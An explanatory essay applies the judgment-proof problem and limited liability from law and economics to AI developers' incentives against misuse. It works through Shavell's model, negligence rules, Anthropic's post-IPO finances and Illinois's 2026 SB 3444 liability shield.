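# The judgment-proof problem and limited liability as limits on deterring AI misuse

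## Why liability deters less when the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

The judgment-proof problem is a result in law and economics about people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A court may order a company to compensate everyone it injured, but the victims cannot collect more than the company has. A company that knows this has a financial reason to protect its own assets, but none to guard against harm beyond what it could pay. Limited liability also caps the owners' losses at what they invested, because shareholders do not owe the company's unpaid debts.

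The problem matters for artificial intelligence because of misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by someone other than its developer to cause harm. Developers here are companies that train and release frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. If such a model helped someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, the damages could exceed the value of even a very large company. The threat of a lawsuit would then deter carelessness less than the size of the harm suggests. How much less depends on the legal rule, the kind of precaution and how far the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

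### Liability as an incentive

Tort law is the part of private law that requires people to compensate those they injure. Besides helping the victim, it gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. A café owner who must pay for a customer's broken hip has a reason to salt the icy step outside. If the owner would pay the full cost of every fall, they will keep salting as long as it reduces the expected cost of falls by more than the price of the salt.

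Legal systems impose this duty to pay in two main ways. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. A typical case is a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that results from taking less care than the law requires. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages owes damages, but a careful driver who hits one after skidding on an invisible patch of oil does not.

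Both rules assume that the defendant can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who owns $30,000 and faces liability of $100,000. That person would lose everything in an accident costing $30,000, so one costing $100,000 is no worse for them. Shavell calls anyone who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", though lawyers sometimes reserve the term for people with no assets. By Shavell's definition, even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

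If a restaurant company poisons its customers and the claims exceed its assets, the company goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose their shares, but limited liability lets them keep their houses. An uninsured driver doesn't have limited liability but can still be judgment-proof if he has too little money to pay the damages. Limited liability and being judgment-proof are therefore separate, though they often occur together.

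### Shavell's model

J. S. Summers's law-review comment *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) was an early formal analysis of the judgment-proof problem. Most later work starts from Shavell's version, which added insurance and the decision whether to engage in a risky activity at all.

In the model a firm chooses a level of care, written x. For an AI developer, care means whatever it spends or gives up to make harm less likely, including delayed releases and lost sales. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the accident happens it causes a harm of fixed size h. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

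x + p(x)h

The efficient level of care minimises this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Before that point, an extra dollar of care reduces expected harm by more than a dollar, and beyond it by less.

Now let the firm be strictly liable, and let y stand for its ability to pay, the most that it and its owners can lose to a judgment. If y is at least as large as h, the firm faces the same sum as society and picks the efficient level on its own. If y is smaller than h, the firm minimises a different sum:

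x + p(x)y

When the harm would exceed what a firm can pay, reducing the probability of that harm is worth less to the firm than to everyone else, so the firm spends less on prevention than it would if it had to pay in full. Shavell proves that such a firm takes more care the more assets it has, and that below some level of assets it takes none.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a catastrophe would cause harm of $10 trillion and a developer has an ability to pay of $1 trillion. Without any care the catastrophe has a probability of 2%, and every $1 billion of care cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. With x in billions of dollars,

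p(x) = 0.02e^(−x)

Spending $5.3 billion on care would be best for society and would leave a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. The developer instead spends $3.0 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.1%, ten times as high.

With this function, a small increase in care is worth its cost as long as the expected loss exceeds $1 billion. The efficient level of care is therefore reached when the expected harm, p(x)h, falls to $1 billion, but the firm stops when its own expected payment, p(x)y, falls to that amount. This leaves a risk h/y times the efficient one, although the firm spends only ln(h/y) billion dollars less on care than is efficient, where ln is the natural logarithm. The shortfall is $2.3 billion when the harm is ten times what the firm can pay. It only doubles, to $4.6 billion, when the harm is a hundred times what the firm can pay, even though the risk is then a hundred times the efficient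 one.

| Ability to pay | Care the firm chooses | Risk that remains | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.02% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.7 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| $50 billion or less | nothing | 2% | $200 billion |

The last row illustrates Shavell's point about firms with few assets. If a firm has $50 billion, even its first dollar of care reduces its expected payments by only a dollar, and if it has less, the saving is less than a dollar. The firm with $1 trillion stops spending on care at $3.0 billion, although one more dollar would save it a dollar and save society ten.

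These results depend partly on the exponential function. The starting probability of 2% drops out of both formulas, provided the firm takes some care. If all safety measures were cheaper, the spending gap would shrink but the risk ratio would stay at ten. However, the returns to care might diminish much faster. If the probability were 0.02/(1 + x), the same developer would spend $3.5 billion where $13.1 billion was efficient, and the risk would be about three times the optimum instead of ten. Nobody has measured which function fits the safeguards on a frontier model. Under either one, a developer that can pay only a tenth of the harm would forgo a good deal of worthwhile spending on safety.

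The model also assumes that a catastrophe always leads to a successful lawsuit. If courts would hold the developer liable only half the time, its expected loss from a catastrophe would fall to $500 billion, and it would spend $2.3 billion and leave a risk of 0.2%. A court can correct for this by doubling the damages if the defendant can pay them, but doubling would not affect this developer's incentives because a single award would already take all its assets.

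A firm decides not only how much care to take but also whether to engage in the risky activity at all, and in both decisions it counts only what it could lose. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant just because its own expected penalty is so small, although the plant could cause losses in the billions. In the running example, the developer spends $3.0 billion on care and has an expected liability of $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion), so it will release the model if the release earns more than $4.0 billion. It would go ahead with a release worth $5 billion, but it should not, because at that level of care the release costs society $13 billion in expectation.

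### Why negligence works differently

Under negligence, a firm that meets the legal standard owes nothing, however bad the outcome. Suppose a court sets the standard at the efficient level, $5.3 billion. The developer can spend that amount and avoid liability. If it spends less, its best choice is to spend $3.0 billion, as under strict liability, and expect to lose another $1 billion in judgments. The developer prefers to be negligent because falling short costs $4.0 billion and complying costs $5.3 billion.

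A richer firm would comply, even if it could pay for much less than the whole harm. In billions of dollars, compliance costs ln(0.02h) and the least costly form of negligence costs ln(0.02y) + 1. Compliance therefore costs less when y exceeds h/e, which is about 37% of the harm, or $3.7 trillion in the example. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, get the same cut-off from a worked example that is mathematically equivalent apart from the starting probability. With the slower-working safeguards described above, where the probability is 0.02/(1 + x), the cut-off is 25%. A developer able to pay for a tenth of the harm falls below both cut-offs.

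Negligence can give a firm that might become insolvent a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. An extra dollar spent on care makes a judgment only slightly less likely under strict liability, but under negligence, the dollar that brings the firm up to the required standard removes its liability entirely. This saving can outweigh the discount that insolvency gives to careless firms. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) describes these effects as opposing subsidies. Insolvency subsidises careless firms because victims absorb the losses those firms cannot pay, while the negligence rule subsidises careful firms because victims also absorb the losses from accidents that happen despite proper care.

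Because the negligence rule subsidizes careful firms, it leads to slightly too much risky activity even among firms with ample assets, as Shavell notes. In the running example, a compliant developer pays $5.3 billion for an activity that costs society $6.3 billion. The difference is the $1 billion of expected harm from the remaining 0.01% risk.

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, offer a general way to find the cut-off. For each level of care below the standard, they divide the money the firm saves by the probability of an accident at that level. The result is the smallest payment after an accident that would make the saving not worthwhile. A firm will comply only if its assets are at least as large as the highest of these figures. In the running example, the highest figure comes from saving exactly $1 billion, which leaves an accident risk of 0.027% and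 gives the same $3.7 trillion.

### What the negligence result assumes about courts

Negligence performs this well only if a court knows the efficient level of care and can find out, after the catastrophe, how much care the firm took. The court must also make a negligent firm pay for all the harm, including harm that would have happened even if the firm had been careful. Stremitzer and Tabbach explain that Grady and Kahan had earlier objected that this last assumption misdescribes the law, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the negligence caused the injury.

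In Kahan's example, the owner of a cricket ground must build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one. If a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet and hits someone, the owner is liable, but if it clears at eleven feet the owner owes nothing, because the required fence would not have stopped it. Under this rule, negligence loses its advantage over strict liability for a judgment-proof firm. A careless firm pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, so its expected liability no longer jumps when its care falls below the standard. It therefore chooses the same care as under strict liability, whatever its assets. In the running example, the assets a firm needs before it will take proper care rise from 37% of the harm to 100%.

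It is less clear whether real courts are this exact, because they can rarely tell which accidents the missing foot of fence would have prevented. Stremitzer and Tabbach cite American medical cases in which plaintiffs could win by showing that negligence had raised the risk and was a substantial factor in the injury. They also cite German decisions that shift the burden of proof to a grossly negligent defendant. The 37% figure still holds where courts reason this way.

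Under the ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", a negligent defendant pays in full if negligence accounts for more than half of the cases of harm, and otherwise pays nothing. The defendant would therefore pay if negligence raised the probability of harm from 20% to 50%, which accounts for 60% of cases, but not if it raised the probability from 40% to 50%, which accounts for 20%. A developer that spent $3.0 billion on care would leave the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 0.01%. Its negligence would account for 90% of catastrophes, so it would lose the case. A wealthier developer could exploit the rule by spending $4.6 billion, which would lower the risk to 0.02%. Negligence would then account for exactly half of the risk, and a plaintiff could not show that it was the more likely cause.

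Stremitzer and Tabbach favour proportional liability, under which a negligent firm pays the harm multiplied by the probability that its negligence was the cause. They show that insolvency weakens this rule no more than it weakens full liability when the standard of care is right, and less when the standard is too high. The rule would not help with the developer in the running example, which would owe nine-tenths of $10 trillion, or $9 trillion, but has only $1 trillion.

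Courts also get the standard wrong, and after a disaster they are likely to set it too high, because precautions that nobody thought necessary look obvious in hindsight. A stricter standard can make a judgment-proof firm less likely to comply. If the court required $6.0 billion of care instead of $5.3 billion, a firm would need $7.4 trillion at stake before it complied, twice as much as under the lower standard. If the standard were above $6.3 billion, even a firm that could pay the entire $10 trillion would risk liability rather than meet it.

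Ganuza and Gomez argue that a court can sometimes get more care by setting a lower standard, because poorer firms ignore a demanding one. The developer with $1 trillion expects to lose $4.0 billion if it is negligent, so it will meet any standard that costs less than that. A standard costing just under $4.0 billion would therefore cut the risk from 0.1% to about 0.04%, which is still almost four times the efficient level. The court must tailor the standard to the defendant's wealth. Ganuza and Gomez concede that this does not work where firms can choose how many assets to keep in the risky business, because a firm could then lower its own standard by keeping fewer assets there.

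### When care costs money, and when it limits the damage

Shavell assumed that care does not use up the assets from which a firm would pay damages. This is reasonable for a driver who pays attention, but less so for a railway that installs crossing gates or a developer that spends billions on security. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped the assumption and found that a firm that might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much.

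When a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes, money it spends on care may be money that would otherwise have gone to victims. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains this as a reduction in the price of care. If the firm spends a dollar on care and an accident happens anyway, it has one dollar less to pay victims. The expected cost of that dollar to the firm is therefore one dollar minus the probability of an accident. At a probability of 30%, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents, and it may well spend too much on care.

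For rare catastrophes, the discount is almost zero. At the developer's chosen risk of 0.1%, it is a tenth of a cent per dollar. A small effect also works in the other direction, because money already spent on care leaves the developer with less to lose. Together, the two effects lower the developer's spending in the running example by about $2 million out of $3.0 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, correctly point out that excessive care can in principle occur even when an accident is very unlikely. But for a developer whose assets just covered the harm and the cost of efficient care, the excess in this example would be roughly $100,000 on a budget of $5.3 billion. Beard's objection is a good one against the general claim that insolvent firms always take too little care, but it offers little reassurance about a pandemic.

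A more worrying complication is that a judgment-proof firm treats care that only makes an accident less harmful quite differently from care that makes it less likely, as Dari Mattiacci and de Geest showed in their 2003 paper. Their 2004 paper gives an example with assets of 100. If the harm is 120 and the firm cuts back on care so that the probability of an accident doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24 and the firm's expected payment rises from 10 to 20, so the firm bears most of the increase. If instead the probability stays at 10% and the cutback doubles the harm from 120 to 240, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10 because an accident would take all its assets in either case.

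A firm has reason to spend the right amount on limiting the damage from an accident if it would remain solvent afterward, and no reason to spend anything if it would be insolvent. In the case of AI misuse, refusing dangerous requests and screening customers make an attack less likely, while keeping records that help investigators trace a pathogen, or warning health authorities early, would mostly reduce the number of deaths once an attack had begun. If an early warning could halve a $10 trillion harm, a developer with $1 trillion would still lose the full $1 trillion, so strict liability would give it no reason to build the warning system.

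Under strict liability, a firm has reason to adopt a measure that reduces the harm from an accident only if its assets exceed the remaining harm by more than the cost of the measure divided by the probability of an accident. Suppose a warning system costs $100 million a year and the annual probability of an attack is 0.1%. The firm's assets must then exceed the remaining harm by more than $100 billion, because it pays for the system every year but uses it, on average, only one year in a thousand. A negligence rule gives a much stronger incentive here. If the law required the warning system and held firms liable for harm only when they lacked it, any firm with more than $100 billion in assets would install it, however large the catastrophe. The caveats about courts apply to this result too.

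Most real precautions reduce both the likelihood and the severity of harm, as driving slowly does for crashes, and here judgment-proof firms again take too little care. Where a firm can buy the two kinds of safety separately, it may shift money from reducing severity to reducing likelihood. A shipowner, for instance, might save on lifeboats, which mainly protect other people, and spend more than is efficient on radar, which helps prevent accidents the owner would have to pay for. An AI developer has a similar reason to spend its safety budget on prevention and neglect measures that would limit the harm if prevention failed.

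### What limited liability adds

Limited assets and limited liability have similar effects on care, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest treat them, together with legal caps on damages, as a single upper limit on what a defendant can lose. However, a firm's limited assets cap what victims can collect, while limited liability means that the owners can lose no more than the value of their shares.

The Manville Corporation is an example of both the judgment-proof problem and limited liability. For decades, the company concealed the health effects of the asbestos in its products. In 1982, facing more than 16,500 lawsuits, it filed for bankruptcy, as Hou recounts. The claims were against the company, and none of its shareholders had to pay for the damage personally.

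When a firm has debt, its shareholders stand to lose less than the firm's total assets. Suppose the developer in the running example had financed $400 billion of its $1 trillion in assets with loans. A catastrophic judgment would wipe out the shareholders' $600 billion, and the rest of the loss would fall on lenders, who would also compete with the victims for whatever was left. Managers who acted purely for the shareholders would consider only the $600 billion loss, spend $2.5 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.17%. Lenders could encourage more care by charging careless developers higher interest, but only if they could tell which developers were careless.

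Companies can also lower both caps on purpose. A taxi owner can put each cab into its own company, so that a crash exposes only one cab to claims. Ganuza and Gomez note that companies can do the same on a larger scale by outsourcing risky work or using subsidiaries with too little capital, but that courts often detect and punish the extreme cases.

Shavell (1986) suggested that a combination of remedies would probably work best, since each has a weakness. Making others liable, such as a parent company or shareholders, reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the firm does. Safety regulation directly governs how much care a firm takes, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the risk. A firm that follows the rules also does not pay for the harm it may still cause, so it may take up the activity too readily. Criminal penalties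 can deter people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, although prison is costly to society. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returned to rules that make firms hold assets or buy insurance before they may operate.

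## An AI-enabled pandemic set against a developer's balance sheet

In the running example, a pandemic causes $10 trillion in harm and the developer can pay $1 trillion. Both numbers are invented but reasonable for a severe pandemic and a leading AI developer in late 2026.

### What a catastrophe would cost

In a 2020 estimate that was partly a forecast, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. About half of that was lost economic output, and the rest was the value they assigned to early deaths and to physical and mental illness. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses the estimate as a reference point for AI-enabled attacks and points out that an engineered virus could be more contagious and deadly than the coronavirus. The estimate also covers only one country.

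Another approach is to multiply the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive this value from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies generally use somewhat higher figures. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, not counting business closures or nonfatal illness.

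Courts would probably award much less. In most American states, damages for a wrongful death depend heavily on the income and support the family lost, so the death of a retired person without dependants may bring only a small award. A restaurant that loses its customers in a lockdown usually can't recover the lost income from whoever caused the outbreak, because the law generally compensates strangers for financial losses only when they follow from an injury or property damage. This rule would exclude much of the lost output in the $16 trillion estimate. Punitive damages for reckless conduct and lawsuits from victims abroad could raise the total.

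Suppose courts awarded an average of $2 million per death. A million deaths would then produce claims of $2 trillion, a fifth of the harm. Even a developer that could pay those claims in full would weigh only $2 trillion against the cost of care, and in the running example it would leave a risk five times the efficient one. Assets beyond $2 trillion would not improve its incentives, because it would owe no more than that. A developer with $1 trillion would still be limited by its assets, since they are less than the claims.

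An attack on infrastructure could do far less damage than a pandemic. Friedman compares such an attack to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage in 2005. Much of this was damage to buildings, for which courts routinely award compensation. A cyberattack that cut off power without breaking anything would mostly cause lost income, so its victims might recover a smaller share of their losses.

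### What Anthropic could lose and what victims could collect

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the easiest company to examine because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed just above $97, or about $1.75 trillion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

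For deterrence, the best measure of a developer's ability to pay is its market value, because that is what shareholders would lose if a judgment left them with nothing. But market value can change quickly. Before Anthropic's share sale, some investors lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In the running example, a developer worth $2 trillion would spend $3.7 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.05%. With the same models but a value of $1.5 trillion, it would spend $3.4 billion and leave a risk a third higher.

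Anthropic's assets are worth far less than its valuation. At the end of June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The public share sale brought in about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft raised another $26 billion. Not counting what it has earned or spent since June, the company would have about $237 billion.

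A developer's net assets, meaning everything it owns minus everything it owes, can shrink because its business is doing well, so they are a poor guide to what it could pay in damages. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had most of it, despite accumulated losses of $132.9 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that $113.2 billion of the losses came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and related liabilities. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the noteholders, and its accountants recorded the increase as a loss.

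If Anthropic could not pay a judgment, a bankruptcy court would divide the company's assets. Under American law, lenders with collateral, such as a data centre, take its value first. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes come next. Injured people then share the remainder with suppliers and ordinary bondholders, in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive something only after all these creditors have been paid in full.

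The suppliers' claims could be large. Anthropic disclosed contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Much of this is for computing power, some of which the company must pay for even if unused. A bankrupt company can reject such contracts, but its suppliers can then claim for their losses, minus what they earn by renting the capacity to someone else.

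Suppose the suppliers claimed $450 billion, the victims of a pandemic had won $2 trillion, and the court had $237 billion to distribute. The victims would collect about $190 billion, or just under 10 cents on the dollar. They might receive less if Anthropic borrowed more. The Korea Times reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC he would like to use debt in the future. Any lender that required collateral would rank ahead of the victims.

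The rest of Anthropic's market value would be hard to turn into cash. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI start-ups' assets are mostly software, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which are difficult to sell when a company fails. California also does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit when the board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A bankruptcy court could try to keep the business open and give its shares to the victims, but this would work only if engineers and customers stayed after the company's model had helped someone kill a million people.

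The loss that deters shareholders can therefore be much larger than the compensation victims receive. Anthropic's shareholders could lose $1.5 trillion in a disaster while victims collected about an eighth of that. The prospect of that loss gives shareholders a reason to want the company to be careful, even though most of the lost value would never reach victims.

After an AI-enabled pandemic, the developer could lose value even if nobody sued, because customers might leave and governments might shut down the model. If this alone would destroy 60% of the company's value, a judgment could take only the remaining 40%.

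Insurance might help with smaller claims. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic warned that people could use its models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. After a catastrophic incident, even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the losses, the filing said, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already considered using investors' money to settle claims that insurers would not fully cover, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). This might pay victims sooner, but if the money already belonged to the developers, it would not increase how much they could pay.

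### Which developers could pay for which disasters

Other developers range from some of the world's largest companies to small start-ups. Trout collected figures for many of them in mid-2025. Alphabet, which owns Google, had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion that March, a figure now well out of date. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was worth about $6 billion.

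| Developer | Market value | Cash or net assets | Could it pay $125 billion? | Could it pay $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Low trillions (mid-2025) | Net assets in the hundreds of billions | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion at the offer price (November 2026) | About $237 billion in cash and investments | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | $300 billion (March 2025) | Little public information | On 2025 figures, only with new money from investors | No |
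| Mistral | $6 billion (mid-2025) | Little public information | No | No |

Paying $125 billion would hurt even Anthropic, which is relying on the same cash to meet its computing contracts. Other lawsuits could also reduce its reserves. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI believe the largest developers already face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, including claims about copyright and harm from chatbots.

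Still, strict liability could work well for a disaster of this size if the developer is large. Suppose an infrastructure attack would cause $125 billion of harm, with the same 2% starting probability and the same returns to care as in the running example. The efficient amount of care is $0.9 billion, and a developer that could pay for all the harm would spend that much. A developer worth $6 billion would spend nothing on care, because the first dollar would reduce its expected losses by only 12 cents. A small company's models may be less useful to an attacker, which would lower the starting probability. But if the company has released an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies after discovering a problem.

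Even the largest developers would run out of money paying for the harm from an AI-enabled pandemic. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion would lose $1 trillion whether it caused $1 trillion of harm or $10 trillion. Weil makes this point in *Your AI Breaks It?* about an AI system that kills a million people.

This limit on losses affects which risks a developer tries to reduce, as well as how much it spends. Suppose two attacks each have a 0.1% probability, one killing 100,000 people and the other a million, and the developer must choose between a safeguard that prevents the first and one that prevents the second. At $10 million a life, preventing the smaller attack is worth $1 billion to society and preventing the larger one is worth $10 billion. If courts awarded damages equal to the harm, either safeguard would save a developer with $1 trillion the same $1 billion in expected losses.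 It would choose whichever cost less, even if that left the deadlier attack possible.

### A $20 billion delay

The developer in the running example could increase its spending on care gradually, but other decisions are all or nothing. Suppose a developer could postpone a release until it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against biological misuse. The delay would cost $20 billion, somewhat more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and would cut the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point.

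The delay would save society $100 billion in expected harm, five times its cost. But a developer that could lose at most $1 trillion would save only $10 billion and would release the model on time. Society would lose a net benefit of $80 billion. This is much worse than the earlier result, in which the same developer spent $2.3 billion less than the efficient amount. Insolvency does the most damage when a safety measure costs more than it is worth to the developer but much less than it is worth to everyone else. Here, that includes any delay costing between $10 billion and $100 billion.

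The developer would need to have at least $2 trillion at stake for the delay to be worth its cost. Anthropic was worth about that much when trading opened on its first day, and less at the close. However, growth may not solve the problem, because a more valuable company probably loses more when it delays a release. The $20 billion cost is 2% of this developer's value, and the delay removes a 1% chance of losing all of it. If both percentages stayed the same as the company grew, its shareholders would be better off without the delay even at a value of $5 trillion.

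A negligence rule could improve the developer's incentives if courts treated releasing the model without the delay as careless. Suppose the delay cut the risk from 2% to 1%. By delaying, the developer would avoid liability for the whole 2%, not only for the percentage point that the delay removes. A developer with $1 trillion would reduce its expected liability by $20 billion, just enough to cover the cost of the delay.

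### Whether racing matters more than insolvency

Trout argued that competition distorts developers' decisions at least as much as the limit on what they can pay. He considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if their investors did not panic. He thought xAI was in a stronger position than one would expect from its revenue, partly because its owner, Elon Musk, was worth about $374 billion. But limited liability would let Musk keep that fortune even if xAI went bankrupt.

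Trout had previously treated insolvency as the industry's main distortion, and he says his new conclusion surprised him. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

Trout thinks the race to dominate a new market matters more. Investors had valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, presumably because they expected the market to become enormous. Developers have a commercial reason to fix problems that annoy customers, such as a chatbot's false answers, but work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and competitors can often copy the results. A start-up that falls behind may lose its funding long before any catastrophe happens. Trout also thinks founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, which could lead them to underestimate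 the danger.

Some of his evidence comes from news reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence supports the claim that developers take too little care, but it is weak evidence that racing is the main reason, because a judgment-proof developer with no competitors might also rush its tests.

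Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, although he says it did not fund the research. He thinks insurance could do little about the insolvency of the largest developers, but he argues that compulsory cover could counteract the effects of racing, a conclusion that favors insurers.

Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but investors valued it at 25 times that in November 2026. Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment several times over from its cash, so Trout's doubts about its ability to pay a claim of that size no longer apply. However, he chose $20 billion to examine what commercial insurance could do, and the harm in the running example is 500 times larger. A developer that could comfortably pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay for a pandemic.

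The thought experiment about cash also fails to show that insolvency is unimportant. Shareholders already own a company's cash, so requiring the company to keep it in the bank barely changes what they could lose. Even if the developer in the running example raised an extra $20 billion from investors, its ability to pay would rise by only 2%, and it would spend about $20 million more on care. Shavell's model therefore makes the same prediction as Trout's intuition. A better test is whether Altman or Musk would behave differently if his company's owners had to pay for all $10 trillion of the harm.

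Trout also objects that the judgment-proof model counts only a company's current assets and ignores its future profits. This is a good reason to use market value instead of cash, because market value includes the profits investors expect. For Anthropic, the offer price implied a value more than ten times its cash and investments in June. Counting future profits raises the cap but doesn't remove it, since even $1.5 trillion is much less than $10 trillion.

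The founders may believe their company is worth much more than investors think. Anthropic's filing put the annual value of the world's knowledge work at about $40 trillion, according to Mint, and a founder who expects to capture a good part of this market may think bankruptcy would cost far more than $1.5 trillion. Such optimism makes both catastrophe and delay look more costly to the founder, since every lost month might mean a smaller share of that market.

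Racing and insolvency can reinforce each other, as Friedman argues. Suppose $15 billion of the $20 billion cost of the delay comes from sales that go to competitors. Society loses little when customers buy a similar product elsewhere, so the delay costs society only about $5 billion. If all developers agreed to delay together, the company would lose only that $5 billion and would accept the delay to save $10 billion in expected losses. Without such an agreement, it would still accept the full $20 billion cost if it had to pay for the entire harm, because the delay would then save it $100 billion in expected losses. Solving either problem would therefore be enough. But if the delay cost $15 billion even without competition, stopping the race would not be enough for a developer with $1 trillion, because the delay would save it only $10 billion.

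Some of the motives that Trout describes lie outside the model. Founders who think that the first company to build very powerful AI will shape humanity's future may hurry even when hurrying is bad for shareholders. Concern for other people could have the opposite effect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. But Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, so a potential victim could not use that duty to force a delay.

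When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as a sign that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. For a company worth $1 trillion, the $20 billion delay would mean giving up $10 billion of expected shareholder value to protect other people. If its founders owned 10% of the shares, as Anthropic's do, they would bear about $1 billion of that loss.

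## The Illinois bills of 2026: whether a developer pays for someone else's attack

The running example has mostly been based on the assumption that victims of a catastrophe would sue the developer and win. But when someone misuses a model, the attacker is the obvious person to blame. The attacker will probably be dead, in prison or far too poor to pay, so victims would turn to the developer, which would argue that it shouldn't have to pay for someone else's attack. The more often courts agree, the less reason a developer has to take care. In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have settled the question in developers' favour for the largest disasters.

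### A shield, a ban and an audit law

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February. The bill covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

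Under SB 3444, a developer would have owed nothing for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model's risks at release. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer that failed to notice how easily users could bypass its safeguards might be negligent without being reckless, and the bill would have protected it if it met the other conditions.

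The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer chose all of these, and the bill set no minimum level of safety. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

Because of the size threshold, families could sue a developer whose carelessness helped someone make a pathogen that killed 90 people, but not if the pathogen killed 900. The shield therefore covered the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. It did not cover every kind of misuse. If someone used a model as a tool to break into a power grid and directed each step, the attack would fall outside the definition because a human was in control.

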